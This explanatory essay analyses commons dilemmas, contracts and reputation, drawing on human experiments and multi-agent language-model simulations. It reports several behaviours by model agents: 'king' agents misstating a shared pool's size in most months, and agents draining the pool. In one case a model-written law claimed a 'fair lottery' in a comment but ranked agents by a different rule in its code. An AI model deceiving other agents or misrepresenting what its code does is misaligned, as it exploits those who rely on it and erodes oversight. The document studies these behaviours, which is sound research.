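The same power did much less harm in a public goods game with identical payoffs. Players started with $10 each, and the experimenters tripled whatever they put into a group fund. The peasants' contributions were worth about as much as peasants in the other game had left in the pool, yet the kings took only 63 cents on average. Cox and colleagues explain this by reciprocity. A contribution to an empty fund looks like a gift, which a king may want to repay, whereas peasants who take anything from a full pool look ungenerous even if they leave a lot. *Provision versus Appropriation in Symmetric and Asymmetric Social Dilemmas* (Cox, Ostrom and colleagues, 2012) reports the same contrast between the two kinds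 of game.

These games lasted one round, so the kings had no future harvests to protect. *Power asymmetry in repeated play of provision and appropriation games* (Cox, Sadiraj and Walker, 2024) tested repeated play and again found that unequal power did harm. The powerful player had both better information and the right to take what others had provided or left.

### A king with a future to protect

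Borah (2026), in *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons*, adapted the experiment to language models in a simulation called SovSim. Four agents share a pool of $120 for up to twelve months. After each month's harvest the remaining pool doubles, up to $120, but if less than $12 remains, it collapses for good. Each month an agent earns

(amount it takes)/3 + (pool left after everyone has taken)/4.

Taking one $3 unit therefore gives the taker $1 and costs each of the four agents, including the taker, $0.75, so the taker gains $0.25 and the group loses $2. Unlike fish left in the lake, money left in this pool pays everybody at once, so the group does best by taking nothing, which would earn it $1,440 over the year. The pool also lasts if the agents take $60 a month between them, or $15 each, but they then earn only $960.

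Borah compared four conditions:

- Four equals choose at the same time, and each can take up to $30.
- A boss chooses after three workers, with the same $30 limit.
- A king chooses after three peasants and can take everything they leave.
- A king with the same right also announces the size of the pool before the peasants choose, and may misstate it. The peasants don't see the true figure.

A king who understands the doubling rule has good reason to be patient. Once only $60 remains, taking another $3 adds $0.25 to the king's earnings this month but removes $6 from next month's pool. Taking all of that $6 next month would earn the king $2. If the peasants don't change their behaviour, the king's best plan is to take the pool down to $60 each month and empty it in the last month.

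| King's plan | Each peasant takes | King's year | Each peasant's year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Take everything in the first month | $15 | $25 | $5 |
| Leave $60 until the last month, then take everything | $15 | $245 | $225 |
| Leave $60 until the last month, then take everything | $9 | $317 | $201 |

The patient king profits from the peasants' restraint, as the last two rows show. He can do so without endangering the pool, because a king who moves last can see how much the peasants have held back and take exactly that much more. The exploiter on the lake had to commit to 30 tons and hope that the others would cut their catch.

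Moving last can also be a weakness. If the peasants take $18 each, a patient king can take only $6 without shrinking the pool, and it earns $17 that month while each peasant earns $21. Peasants who expect such a king have good reason to take more, since the pool will end the month at $60 anyway. The king has an advantage only if the peasants fear it will take everything, or if they hold back regardless.

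### Which groups lasted

In each run, copies of the same model filled all four roles. The table gives the average number of months the pool survived and, in brackets, how many of the five runs lasted all twelve.

| Model | Equals | Boss | King | King who announces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 12.0 (5) | 12.0 (5) | 12.0 (5) | 8.0 (3) |
| GPT-5 | 12.0 (5) | 12.0 (5) | 3.8 (0) | 2.8 (0) |
| o3 | 12.0 (5) | 8.4 (2) | 7.2 (2) | 8.6 (1) |
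| Llama-3.3-70B | 12.0 (5) | 7.8 (2) | 2.0 (0) | 1.2 (0) |
| GPT-4o-mini | 12.0 (5) | 4.4 (0) | 1.0 (0) | 1.2 (0) |
| o4-mini | 8.8 (2) | 4.8 (0) | 1.2 (0) | 1.2 (0) |

Compared with equals, the survival rate fell by an average of 53.3 per cent under a boss, 76.7 per cent under a king and 86.7 per cent under a king who announced the size of the pool. Borah also tested five other models, for which the falls were 12, 68 and 88 per cent. The boss mattered much less for these models, and the whole 12 per cent fall came from one of them, Grok-4.1. This is closer to the results for people, where a boss made no detectable difference and a king made a large one. The right to take without limit is clearly dangerous with both people and models, while moving last under the same limit as everyone else harms some models and not others.

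A group's survival can hide exploitation, however. GPT-5's groups lasted all twelve months under a boss because the workers took less to offset what the boss took. The boss took about $30 a month and each worker about $9, which kept the total just under $60. The reported earnings are consistent with them doing this for eleven months and then all taking $30 in the last. In that case, the boss would have made about $293 over the year and each worker about $216. The group's total earnings were slightly higher than those of GPT-5's groups of equals, which took slightly more in total. The boss had the same legal limit as the workers but took the full amount every month, much like the fisher who takes 30 tons while the others cut back to 5.

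The limit still protected the pool, which lasted 8.2 months on average under a boss and 4.5 under a king across the first six models. When Borah paired the runs by model and random seed, the pool lasted longer under the boss in 22 of 30 pairs and equally long in seven. The limit works like the stint on old English pastures, except that the simulation enforces it automatically.

### GPT-4o and GPT-5 under a king

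With both models, every pool lasted under a boss, but the models behaved differently under a king. GPT-4o's peasants took about $12 each, while its king took roughly $15 to $20 a month through the eleventh month and about $75 in the twelfth. In one run, the king explained the change by writing that "there is no need to consider sustainability or regeneration" in the final month. The king's earlier restraint therefore looks more like the patient plan in the table above than a general unwillingness to exploit the peasants.

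GPT-5's pools lasted 3.8 months on average. In the first month its peasants took $15.60 each and its king took $25.80, about $73 in total, which was already too much. The peasants did not take much more than an equal share at first, but they exceeded it in about 64 per cent of all their choices, compared with 8 per cent when they worked under a boss. One peasant argued that taking the full $30 gave it the highest guaranteed payoff, because the king might empty the pool.

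If such a peasant is right about what the king will do, it is also right that taking more will earn it more that month. When a king takes everything, a peasant earns a third of what it took, so taking $30 earns it $10 and taking $15 earns it only $5. Peasants run by o3 and o4-mini often reasoned the same way. This resembles the panic that Hardin described, but here it can begin before anyone has overharvested.

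Other groups failed for different reasons. Llama-3.3-70B's peasants took $15 each in the first month, and its king took $60 of the remaining $75. The pool regrew to $30, and the peasants then took $9 each. That would have been modest in a full pool, but here it left only $3. GPT-4o-mini's kings ruined the pool almost alone. One took $72 of the $78 that remained after its peasants' turn, saying that this left a reasonable amount to regrow.

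That king did not even maximise its payoff for the month, since taking all $78 would have earned it 50 cents more. The prompts may have encouraged mistakes like this. They gave the formula for "Your Payoff This Month" without telling agents to maximise their earnings over the year, and the versions Borah published explain the doubling but not that a remainder below $12 ends the game. Even without that rule, $6 would have needed five months without any harvest to grow back to $120. In a separate test, GPT-4o-mini correctly identified a sustainable harvest every time it was asked, but it did not apply that calculation as king.

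Borah attributes the collapses mainly to the leader, because pools collapsed sooner in models whose leaders took a larger share of what the other agents had left (a correlation of −0.93 across the six models). But a leader's share can also be high because the others left so little. o4-mini's leaders took 90 per cent of the remainder on average, but the other agents had each taken $27 in the first month. Even if the leader had taken nothing, their harvest would have shrunk the pool to $78 by the next month.

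### How restrained were the human kings?

Human kings took $48.16 in the first month, not $18.16 as Borah reports. The graph in the human study shows $30 minus the amount taken, so $48.16 appears as −$18.16. Borah's conclusion that GPT-4o's kings, who took $17.40, came closest to human ones rests on this misreading. Borah also takes the accompanying figure of $13.41 to be the whole remaining pool, but it is the amount each peasant left out of a possible $30. If the pool had held only $13.41, the kings could not have taken $18.16 from it.

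| Who played | Each peasant took | Left for the king | King took |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | $16.60 | $70 | $48 |
| GPT-4o | $12.00 | $84 | $17 |
| o3 | $19.80 | $61 | $13 |
| GPT-5 | $15.60 | $73 | $26 |
| o4-mini | $27.00 | $39 | $29 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | $15.00 | $75 | $60 |
| GPT-4o-mini | $14.80 | $76 | $73 |

Human kings took more than the kings of four of the six models. This doesn't show that the models are kinder, because the people were playing a single round and the models were in the first of twelve monthly rounds. A selfish king should take everything in a single round but hold back in the first of twelve. Surprisingly, the Llama-3.3-70B and GPT-4o-mini kings took more than people did, even though they had eleven more months to lose.

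### A king who announces the size of the pool

A king can gain by understating the pool, like the fisher who gives the others a false count of the lake. If the king announces $100 when the pool holds $120, a peasant who wants a fair and sustainable share will take $12 instead of $15. In one published example, GPT-4o's peasant took only $9, as did the other two peasants. The king could then have taken $33 and left $60, earning $26 that month while the peasants earned $18 each. The king took $60 instead, and the pool shrank to $66.

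Kings misstated the pool in 108 of 115 months:

| Model | Months with a false figure | Average error | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 40 of 40 | $17 | Too low |
| GPT-5 | 14 of 14 | $31 | Too low |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 6 of 6 | $18 | Too low |
| o3 | 39 of 43 | $44 | Too low |
| o4-mini | 3 of 6 | $120 | Too low |
| GPT-4o-mini | 6 of 6 | $26 | Too high |

The pool never holds more than $120, so an error of $120 means that o4-mini's kings announced it was empty. GPT-4o-mini's kings overstated the pool. In one run, the king announced $150, and a peasant noticed that this was above the maximum, became suspicious and took only $9, although overstating the pool might be expected to make peasants take more and leave less for the king.

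These figures are weak evidence of whether the models would lie without encouragement. The prompt told these kings that their figure need not be true and asked them to explain their "strategy" for the announcement. It also warned the peasants that the king might not be truthful. The peasants had grounds to doubt any figure other than $120 in the first month, because their instructions gave that as the pool's value. One o3 peasant heard $80 and wrote that it knew the true figure was $120.

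The peasants' responses differed between models. GPT-5's peasants took more than an equal share in 29 per cent of choices, down from 64 per cent under a king who made no announcement, while their king did so every month. Llama-3.3-70B's peasants stopped taking more than an equal share altogether, but GPT-4o's peasants did so more often, up from under 1 per cent of choices to 17 per cent. In a separate test, o4-mini identified false announcements perfectly, but its pools lasted only 1.2 months, because a peasant who knows the true figure still cannot stop the king from taking the rest.

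Across the first six models, the power to misstate the pool had no statistically detectable effect on how long it lasted. The average fell by 0.7 months, which could easily be chance. But the king's average share of the remaining pool rose from about 56 to 65 per cent, and earnings became less equal. In the statistical appendix, Borah therefore describes misreporting as redistributing the pool more than destroying it, although the main text says that it accelerates collapse.

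That test left out the other five models, including Gemini-3.1-Flash, which shows the extra damage most clearly. Its pools lasted all twelve months in every run under an ordinary king, but exactly three months under a king who could announce. DeepSeek-V3.2 was unaffected, with three of five runs surviving in both conditions. The other three models' pools collapsed within two months even under an ordinary king, so misreporting could hardly make things worse.

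Even Gemini's collapse may not be due to the false figures. The condition also hides the true pool size from the peasants and warns them that the king may lie, which could change how they act even if he were honest. Separating these effects would require a further condition in which the peasants get the same warning and still can't see the pool, but the king has to announce the true figure.

### Titles, repeated runs and the last month

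Words such as "king" and "peasant" might prompt a model to act out a familiar story. Borah tested this by replacing them with neutral labels such as "Agent D" while leaving the rules unchanged. GPT-4o's pools still lasted twelve months in all five runs, with the leader taking 30 per cent of the remainder each month, and GPT-4o-mini's collapsed after about one month, with the leader taking 98 per cent. Titles evidently don't explain those two results. But of the original six models, these two had the most and least durable pools. The test did not include GPT-5, which cooperated under a boss and collapsed under a king, and so might have been more sensitive to the title.

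The five runs per condition also give less evidence than five independent runs would, because Borah set the models to choose their most likely output every time, which tended to make repeated runs nearly identical. Several models had exactly the same total earnings in all five. With more randomness, GPT-4o lost one run in five under a king and GPT-4o-mini still lost them all, so the difference between those two remains. For o3, whose pools sometimes lasted the year and sometimes collapsed early, five runs are too few to establish even a drop of almost five months in how long the pool lasted.

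When one model plays every role, it is harder to tell whether the king or the peasants depleted the pool. If the model's peasants play as though any king will be greedy, they drain the pool and leave little for the king that the same model plays. Putting GPT-5's peasants under GPT-4o's patient king would show whether they learn to take less. If they still emptied the pool, the king's restraint would not have been enough to preserve it.

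Every prompt also gave the current month "of 12", so the agents knew when the game would end. This affected equals as well as kings. Llama-3.3-70B's equals earned exactly $920 in every run, which is what four agents make by taking $15 each for eleven months and $30 each in the twelfth. The known ending therefore can't by itself explain why kings did so much more damage, but it may have made the damage worse. One o4-mini peasant reasoned backwards from the last month and concluded that everyone would take the maximum from the start.

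## Contracts between self-interested agents

Borah's peasants had no way to penalize a greedy king for what he took. A contract can provide one, and can make cooperation the best choice even for a purely self-interested agent. But whoever drafts the contract can also use it to shift payoff to themselves.

### Making defection unprofitable

In a prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, the two players can sign a contract before playing that makes a lone defector pay the cooperator an amount p. If both defect, nobody pays.

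A player facing a cooperator now gets 3 by cooperating and 5 − p by defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 2. A player facing a defector gets p by cooperating and 1 by defecting, so cooperating is better if p is above 1. Any payment above 2 therefore makes cooperation the better choice whatever the other player does. With a payment of 2.5, the game looks like this:

| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
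|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 3, 3 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| **Defect** | 2.5, 2.5 | 1, 1 |

Both players have reason to sign, because each expects a payoff of 3 with the contract and 1 without it. Once they sign, neither has to pay, since neither wants to defect. Unlike the grim strategy, the contract works even when the game lasts a single round.

### A contract that exploits the signer

Now suppose that one player drafts the contract and the other can only accept or refuse it. The drafter adds a fee of 1.9, which the other player owes whenever both cooperate. That leaves the other player 1.1 for cooperating. Defecting alone must bring less than this, and 5 − p is below 1.1 only if the penalty is above 3.9. With a penalty of 4, the payoffs (the drafter's first) are:

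| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Drafter cooperates** | 4.9, 1.1 | 4, 1 |
| **Drafter defects** | 1, 4 | 1, 1 |

Both players still do best by cooperating. The drafter gets 4.9 and the other player gets 1.1. A self-interested player accepts 1.1 because refusing leads back to mutual defection and a payoff of 1. If the fee is due on signing, a penalty just above 2 is enough, because the signer can't recover the fee by defecting.

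The drafter gains 3.9 over mutual defection and the signer gains 0.1, a ratio of 39 to 1. Extortion in the repeated game can't produce this result. An extortioner can't earn more than about 4.33 a round, because it has to defect in some rounds, which lowers the pair's total. A contract keeps the total at 6 and changes only the split.

The signer is slightly better off than with no contract, but gets 1.9 less than under an equal contract that would work just as well, so whether it is a victim depends on which of the two it is compared with. If the signer refuses, it loses 0.1 and the drafter loses 3.9, but as with extortion, holding out makes sense only if the drafter might make a better offer.

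### When contracts guarantee the best total

Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Get It in Writing*, extended this idea to games that move through many states, such as a lake whose stock rises and falls. Their model adds two steps before the game:

1. One agent proposes a contract, which specifies what each agent pays or receives for every combination of state and actions. It may also include payments on signing. All payments must add up to zero.
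2. The other agents accept or refuse, and a single refusal is a veto.
3. The agents play the game. If everyone accepted, the contract adjusts their rewards at each step. Otherwise they play for the original rewards.

Agents can still take any action under a contract, which changes only what the action earns them.

Christoffersen and colleagues proved that if everyone can see the full state of the game and the proposer has a rich enough choice of contracts, every subgame-perfect equilibrium gives the group the highest possible total reward. The proof starts from the right to refuse. Nobody accepts less than they would get without a contract, so the proposer can earn at most

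best total for the group − sum of what the others would earn without a contract.

The proposer can reach this limit with a contract based on a plan that achieves the best total. Anyone who departs from the plan pays a penalty as large as the most an agent could earn in the whole game. Every other agent also pays the proposer a signing fee equal to its gain from the contract. This leaves them indifferent between accepting and refusing, but they can't all keep refusing in equilibrium, because the proposer could win them over by lowering the fees slightly. Since the proposer keeps the whole gain, it has an incentive to make the total as large as possible.

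The proof thus secures the best outcome for the group by letting one agent take all the benefit. In the prisoner's dilemma above, the proposer can get up to 6 − 1 = 5, which leaves 1 for the other player. On the lake, the five fishers can catch 600 tons a year if they preserve the stock. Suppose that without a contract they would empty the lake in the first month and get 20 tons each. A proposer could then offer a contract that preserves the lake, gives each of the other four just over 20 tons for the year, and leaves almost 520 for itself. The fisher who committed to catching 30 tons a month got only 360, even when the others gave way. The formula also gives the proposer a reason to make the outcome without a contract worse for the others, if it can do so credibly.

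Christoffersen and colleagues suggest limiting the size of payments to make contracts fairer, though this may lower the group's total payoff. In the prisoner's dilemma, if the fee is due only after mutual cooperation, the penalty must exceed the fee by more than 2, so a limit of 2.5 on every payment keeps the fee below 0.5 and the drafter's payoff below 3.5. But a limit below 2 rules out any penalty large enough to deter defection.

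The theorem also requires a single proposer. That agent may propose repeatedly, but if the right to propose can pass to someone else, agents may sign contracts that don't maximize their total payoff. In an example from Christoffersen and colleagues, the right passes once one player has cooperated while the other defected. The equilibrium contract produces that outcome, which earns the pair one point less than mutual cooperation.

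### Training agents to use contracts

Learning agents may not find an equilibrium even when one exists. They have to learn how to play under each contract while also learning which contracts to propose and accept. Early in training, they estimate the value of contracts poorly, so they can settle on a bad one.

Christoffersen and colleagues dealt with this by splitting training into two phases, a method they call MOCA. In the first, the program imposes contracts at random and the agents learn to play under them. In the second, the agents' play is fixed and they learn only which contracts to propose and accept. To make acceptable contracts easier to find, the second phase counts the votes of only two randomly chosen agents besides the proposer, whereas the theorem requires unanimity.

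The researchers tested groups of two, four and eight agents in five games, including simplified versions of Harvest and Cleanup without the beam. They wrote a contract template for each game and left the agents to choose one number in it, such as the size of a fine.

| Game | What the contract does |
|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma for several players | Defectors pay the others |
| Public goods | Agents pay the others for whatever they fail to invest |
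| Harvest | Agents pay the others for each apple they pick where few apples remain |
| Cleanup | The others pay an agent for each piece of waste it removes |
| Emergency Merge | An ambulance pays cars that let it go first, and cars ahead of it pay the ambulance |

In Cleanup, the contract rewards agents for the work that guilty agents did without reward. In the public goods game, a unit invested by one of N agents returns 1.2/N to each of them, so the investor loses 0.4 per unit when there are two agents and 0.85 when there are eight. The contract can take up to 1.2 from an agent for each unit it withholds, which is enough to make investing the better choice in both cases.

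Contracts brought agents to full cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma at all three group sizes. In the more complex games, ordinary training with contracts often failed as groups grew, but MOCA nearly always matched or beat a central controller trained to maximise the group's total reward. The controller's result may fall short of the best possible one, because its task becomes much harder as the number of agents increases. MOCA did worse than ordinary contract training in the public goods game, where a good contract is easy to find early on. In Harvest with two agents, selfish agents without contracts did best, since the orchard was large enough for them to avoid interfering with each other.

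Agents that could reward each other without a contract did much worse. A selfish agent has no reason to hand over a reward once the other has done the work, so promising one doesn't change anyone's incentives unless the promise is binding in advance.

None of the five contracts has a signing fee, and the reported results are group totals. The experiments are good evidence that learning agents can use a well-designed contract, but they don't test how much a proposer would keep for itself.

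### Promises that nobody has to accept

Binding payments can also fail to produce cooperation. *Endogenous Games and Mechanisms* (Jackson and Wilkie, 2000; journal version 2005) studies games in which all players announce promises of payment at the same time. Each promise binds the player who makes it, without anyone having to accept it.

In the prisoner's dilemma with the usual payoffs, each player could promise to pay the other 2 for cooperating. If both do so, cooperating is always at least as good as defecting, and each gets 3. But the first player can do better with a different promise, to pay 1.1 if only the second player cooperates and 2.1 if both do. If the second player still promises 2, the payoffs become:

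| | Second cooperates | Second defects |
|---|---|---|
| **First cooperates** | 2.9, 3.1 | 2, 3 |
| **First defects** | 3.9, 1.1 | 1, 1 |

The second player now does best by cooperating, whatever the first does, and the first does best by defecting. The first gets 3.9 instead of 3, the second gets 1.1, and their total falls from 6 to 5. The promise of 2.1 gives the first player a reason not to cooperate, even though it looks generous.

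Jackson and Wilkie define a player's solo payoff as the most it could secure if it alone could make promises. Here it is 4, because a player can defect and pay the other just over 1 to cooperate. They proved that two players can settle on an outcome with definite promises only if each gets at least its solo payoff. The players can't each get 4 from a total of 6, so promises can't secure mutual cooperation. In the version of the game they analyse, players end up choosing their promises at random, and the result is inefficient.

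Promises of payment can lower the players' total payoff in a game that would have gone well without them. *Maximizing Social Welfare with Side Payments* (Geffner, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2025) gives an example based on the game of chicken. The best outcome for the pair is for the first player to swerve and the second to go straight, which gives them 1 and 2. But the first player can promise to pay the second 20 if this happens. The first player would then lose heavily by swerving while the second goes straight, so it goes straight whatever the second does. The second then has to swerve, so they get 2 and 0, and the first player never has to pay the 20. A fisher could use such a promise to make a commitment to catching 30 tons a month credible.

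Jackson and Wilkie found that promises can produce efficient outcomes in some versions of the tragedy of the commons, but not in voluntary contributions to a public good. Their results are also more favourable for three or more players. If only one player's actions harm the other, as with a polluter and its victim, the victim can pay the polluter to stop. *Bargaining Mechanisms for One-Way Games* (2015) points out that the victim needs to know the polluter's payoffs to tell how small a payment would be enough.

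### Acceptance and small steps

In some later designs, the other players can reject a contract or cancel it. *Non-cooperative games with preplay negotiations* (2012) describes a design by Ellingsen and Paltseva in which players propose contracts with both rewards and punishments, and the others sign or reject them. In one design that Geffner and colleagues analyse, players make promises and then vote on whether to keep them, and a single vote against cancels them all. The players can plan to cancel everything if anybody departs from the agreed promises. Cancelling returns them to mutual defection, so neither gains by trying the trick in the table above.

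Geffner and colleagues consider it unrealistic that one player could cancel another's binding promise, so they propose a second design. Players make small promises over many rounds and continue only if everyone agrees. If someone refuses, everyone plays the game with the promises made so far. Players may also promise to destroy some of their own payoff.

With the usual payoffs, each player could pledge to destroy part of its payoff if it defects against a cooperator, raising the amount by 0.5 in each of five steps. After the fifth step, a lone defector keeps only 2.5, so both players prefer to cooperate. If either player departs from the plan, the other ends the process and both defect. A player can't escape this outcome with one last promise of 0.5, because that doesn't make up for the 1 a player loses by cooperating against a defector. Geffner and colleagues compare the process to disarmament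 talks, in which countries reduce their arsenals gradually so that neither is ever open to a sudden attack.

Both designs make efficient outcomes possible but don't guarantee that they happen or that they are fair. Apart from a few special cases, players can reach any division of the best total that leaves everyone better off than before. In the prisoner's dilemma, the two players could get 3 each, or one could get 4.9 and the other 1.1. Players who all want an agreement may still disagree about which one, and a default such as an equal split would help.

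### What a contract needs to observe

A contract can punish only what somebody can observe. In the theorem of Christoffersen and colleagues, the contract either depends directly on everyone's actions or relies on the next state of the game to show who departed from the plan. The size of a shared stock often doesn't show this. If a lake holds 40 tons of fish after a month's fishing instead of the expected 50, the fishers know that someone took too much but not who.

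Requiring payments to add up to zero makes this worse. The contract can't fine all five fishers, because someone has to receive the money, and that may be the culprit. A contract that destroyed the fines could deter overfishing by fining everyone, but it would also punish innocent fishers whenever a bad season looked like cheating.

The proposer also has to know what the other agents stand to gain, or it can't tell which offers they will accept. *Equilibrium with Internal Transfers* (2026) proposes a way for agents to learn which payments to offer without knowing each other's payoffs.

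Finally, somebody has to collect the payments. A fisher on a real lake who owes the others 20 tons may refuse to hand them over. In a simulation, the program collects the payments, so an agent can't break a contract. Jackson and Wilkie also assume enforcement, and suggest that it could come from courts, a deposit held by a third party or a concern for reputation.

### Agreements that nobody enforces from outside

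Ostrom, Walker and Gardner (1992), in *Covenants with and without a Sword*, investigated whether people sharing a resource can do without an outside enforcer. The title refers to Thomas Hobbes's claim that covenants without the sword are only words. In their laboratory experiments, any sanctions came from the participants themselves. Some groups could talk, either once or repeatedly, but couldn't sanction one another. Others could sanction one another repeatedly but couldn't talk, and a third set talked once and then could sanction one another repeatedly.

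A contract combines an agreement about what each person should do with a penalty for breaking it, and this design separates the two. In the experiments that Ostrom describes in *Design Principles of Robust Property Rights Institutions*, face-to-face talk was enough to prevent overharvesting, even though purely selfish players should ignore talk that leaves the payoffs unchanged.

Anyone can exploit an agreement without sanctions by promising restraint and then taking more. Such an agreement therefore depends on participants who keep their word, or who stop cooperating once someone breaks theirs. A simulation with language models allows a similar comparison, because all groups can talk but only some can turn their agreements into binding law.

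### Language models that write their own laws

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) uses GovSim-SelfGovern, a simulation built on the lake from GovSim. Each of five agents needs 7 tons of fish a round for twelve rounds, and an agent that can't cover a shortfall from its savings starves. After each harvest, the agents discuss what to do, and each may propose a law in the form of a short computer program. A checker runs the program on a copy of the game, and the agents vote on the laws that pass this check. A law with majority support runs automatically every round until the agents repeal it.

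Laws can cap catches, confiscate what an agent takes above its cap, move savings between agents or into a common treasury, and expel members. The checker rejects laws that create resources from nothing or set a cap too low for an agent to survive. It allows expulsion as long as one agent remains.

Rehm tested eight models from four providers, with five runs per model in each condition. A run counted as a success if it lasted twelve rounds and nobody starved, even if the group had expelled some of its members.

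| Lake | Sustainable catch, at worst | Success with talk only | Success with laws |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plentiful | 50 tons | 52.5% | 75% |
| Declining | 32.5 tons | 5% | 5% |
| Too small for five | 28 tons | 0% | 2.5% |

Binding laws seem to have helped on the plentiful lake, but the evidence is not strong, because the improvement could plausibly be due to chance after Rehm corrects for making six comparisons. On the other two lakes, laws made almost no difference to survival.

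The agents proposed 2,171 laws in these runs and enacted 531. Nearly half the proposals were catch caps, and about 35 per cent of these passed. Another 30 per cent of the proposals were welfare measures, of which 23 per cent passed. Rehm's breakdown has no separate category for fines, so it doesn't show how often groups fined their members.

### When groups expelled their members

Agents often proposed expulsion but rarely voted for it. Of the 366 proposals that would have removed someone immediately, six passed. Two of those six were on the plentiful lake, which could have fed all five agents. Another 98 proposals would have removed members only if a condition was later met, and seven of these proposals passed.

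Expulsion is not always exploitation. On the smallest lake, the sustainable catch eventually falls to 28 tons, which is enough for four agents but not five. Someone has to go unless the group has savings to draw on. Rehm changed how groups on this lake made decisions and what resources they had:

| Condition | Expulsion laws proposed | Enacted | Success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary voting | 147 | 5 | 2.5% |
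| Voting after extended reasoning | 156 | 47 | 27.5% |
| One agent decides | 32 | 32 | 15% |
| Voting, with 100 tons in the treasury | 49 | 5 | 27.5% |

Across the four conditions, groups expelled about 75 of the 800 agents. With extended reasoning, all eleven successful groups succeeded with fewer members. With a treasury, ten of the eleven successful groups kept all five members by sharing out the stored fish, which could cover a shortfall of 7 tons a round for fourteen rounds. When one agent decided alone, it enacted every expulsion law it proposed, and the checker prevented that agent from being expelled.

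Self-interest affected the votes. Before each vote, agents saw a preview of what the law would do if enacted. Under ordinary voting, with or without the treasury, agents who had written an expulsion law voted for it 66 per cent of the time when the preview listed only other agents, but 19 per cent of the time when it included them. They had usually written the law in general terms and learned only from the preview whom it would expel.

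The form of a proposal made an even larger difference. Rehm asked all eight models to vote on several versions of a law that an agent had written. A version that would expel a named agent at once received 8.3 per cent of votes in favour, while one that would expel the same agent only in a later crisis received 54.7 per cent. Most voters had understood the delayed version, since two thirds of them mentioned the removal when they explained their vote. Showing them the full program lowered support to 4.2 per cent for immediate expulsion and 35.4 per cent for delayed expulsion.

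An agent that wanted to remove a competitor would therefore do better to propose a rule for a future emergency than to ask for an expulsion now. Rehm doesn't show that any agent delayed an expulsion for this reason. Of the 66 enacted laws whose preview had shown nobody removed, 24 were in runs where the group later expelled someone.

Voters can also approve a law that doesn't do what its text says. In one run, Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote a law to cut the population when fish ran short, and promised a "fair lottery" in a note in the program. The program instead ranked agents by how long they had been in the game. All five had been there equally long, so their order in a list decided who stayed. The law passed by three votes to two and expelled four of the five agents, including its author and all three who voted for it. The run ended without starvation.

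A single sentence in the prompt could change how agents voted on their own expulsion. On the smallest lake, 91 per cent of agents accepted expulsion after reading that members have a duty to the community, and 2.5 per cent after reading that they should look after themselves. The communal message hardly changed their willingness to expel others, so an agent able to spread it could persuade its competitors to leave. A requirement of due process protected other members most. When Rehm told voters that expulsion required a documented violation, public evidence and an earlier warning, none of which the proposed law provided, support for expelling another agent fell by 28 percentage points. Telling them that the expelled agent would die lowered support by 10 points.

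## Reputation and gossip as a check on exploiters

Reputation requires only that news of an agent's conduct reach the agents it will deal with next, who can then refuse to help it, whereas a contract requires someone to collect the payments. They lose nothing by refusing, while contributors who fine free-riders usually have to spend their own tokens. But the others must be able to withhold something from the exploiter alone. In a shared fishery, for example, if four fishers retaliate against a fifth by no longer limiting their catch, they also harm one another.

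### Helping those who have helped others

Indirect reciprocity means helping those known to have helped others. Game theorists usually study it in a donation game with many players, where a donor can give up an amount c to give a recipient a larger benefit b. No two players meet twice, so any return to the donor has to come from someone other than the recipient.

Zhu, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Talk, Judge, Cooperate*, analyse a version in which each player alternates between donating and receiving. Suppose that players help anyone with a clean record and that a single unjustified refusal ruins a record for good. Let γ be the weight of a payoff one round ahead compared with the same payoff now. A donor who always helps can expect

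−c + γb − γ²c + γ³b − … = (γb − c)/(1 − γ²).

A donor who refuses gets 0 now and 0 in every later round. Helping is therefore at least as good when γ ≥ c/b. With a cost of 1 and a benefit of 3, the threshold is one third:

| Weight on the next round | Value of always helping | Value of refusing |
|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | −0.42 | 0 |
| 0.33 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.67 | 0 |
| 0.9 | 8.95 | 0 |

The threshold is 0.33 if everyone hears about every refusal. It rises to 0.56 if each refusal has a 50% chance of becoming public, and to 0.90 if the chance is 10%.

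Zhu and colleagues prove that universal defection is the only subgame-perfect equilibrium if the players know which round is last, even if everyone sees everything. It is also the only one in an endless game where only the donor and recipient see what the donor did. Cooperation becomes an equilibrium of the endless game if γ ≥ c/b and either everyone can see every action or recipients broadcast what donors did, but universal defection remains an equilibrium too.

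The result for gossip depends on recipients telling the truth, but they have no stake in doing so. How others later treat a recipient depends on its own record as a donor, not on what it says about other agents. Because a recipient loses nothing by lying, even a small gain from it could undo the equilibrium.

### When refusing a defector looks like defection

The simplest way to track reputation is image scoring, which marks players as good if they helped and bad if they refused, whoever the recipient was. Suppose a donor in good standing meets a known defector, with the same cost (1) and benefit (3) and γ = 0.9. Refusing saves the donor 1 but gives it a bad mark, so the next donor refuses to help it and it loses 0.9 × 3 = 2.7. The donor therefore does better by helping the defector, so the threat of refusal no longer deters defection.

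If a donor refuses a defector anyway, it gets a bad mark, so the next donor refuses it and gets a bad mark in turn. One defection can set off an endless chain of refusals, each of which loses a net gain of 2. Lin, Poupart and colleagues (2026), in *The Reciprocity Gradient*, cite earlier proofs that image scoring is unstable under evolution, and explain that norms that also depend on the recipient's standing make justified punishment possible.

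In their proof for a game where everyone sees every action, Zhu and colleagues avoid the problem by having all players defect against everyone forever after the first defection. This is the grim strategy applied to a whole population, so a single mistake would end all cooperation.

Under norms based on standing, a donor's reputation depends on whom they refused to help. *How large language models judge and influence human cooperation* (Pires, Samson and colleagues, 2025) compared four norms in a simulated population of 100. Each member always helped, never helped, or helped only those in good standing, and tended to copy members who earned more. Help was worth five times as much to the recipient as it cost the donor, and everyone agreed on each member's reputation.

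| Norm | Helps someone bad | Refuses someone bad | Cooperation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Image scoring | Good | Bad | 51% |
| Simple standing | Good | Good | 75% |
| Shunning | Bad | Bad | 24% |
| Stern judging | Bad | Good | 96% |

Under all four norms, people gain a good reputation by helping someone good and a bad one by refusing. Shunning does worst because anyone who meets a bad recipient gets a bad reputation whether or not they help. Stern judging probably does better than simple standing because it also gives a bad reputation to people who help defectors. Under simple standing, those people keep their good reputation, and defectors can continue to benefit from their help.

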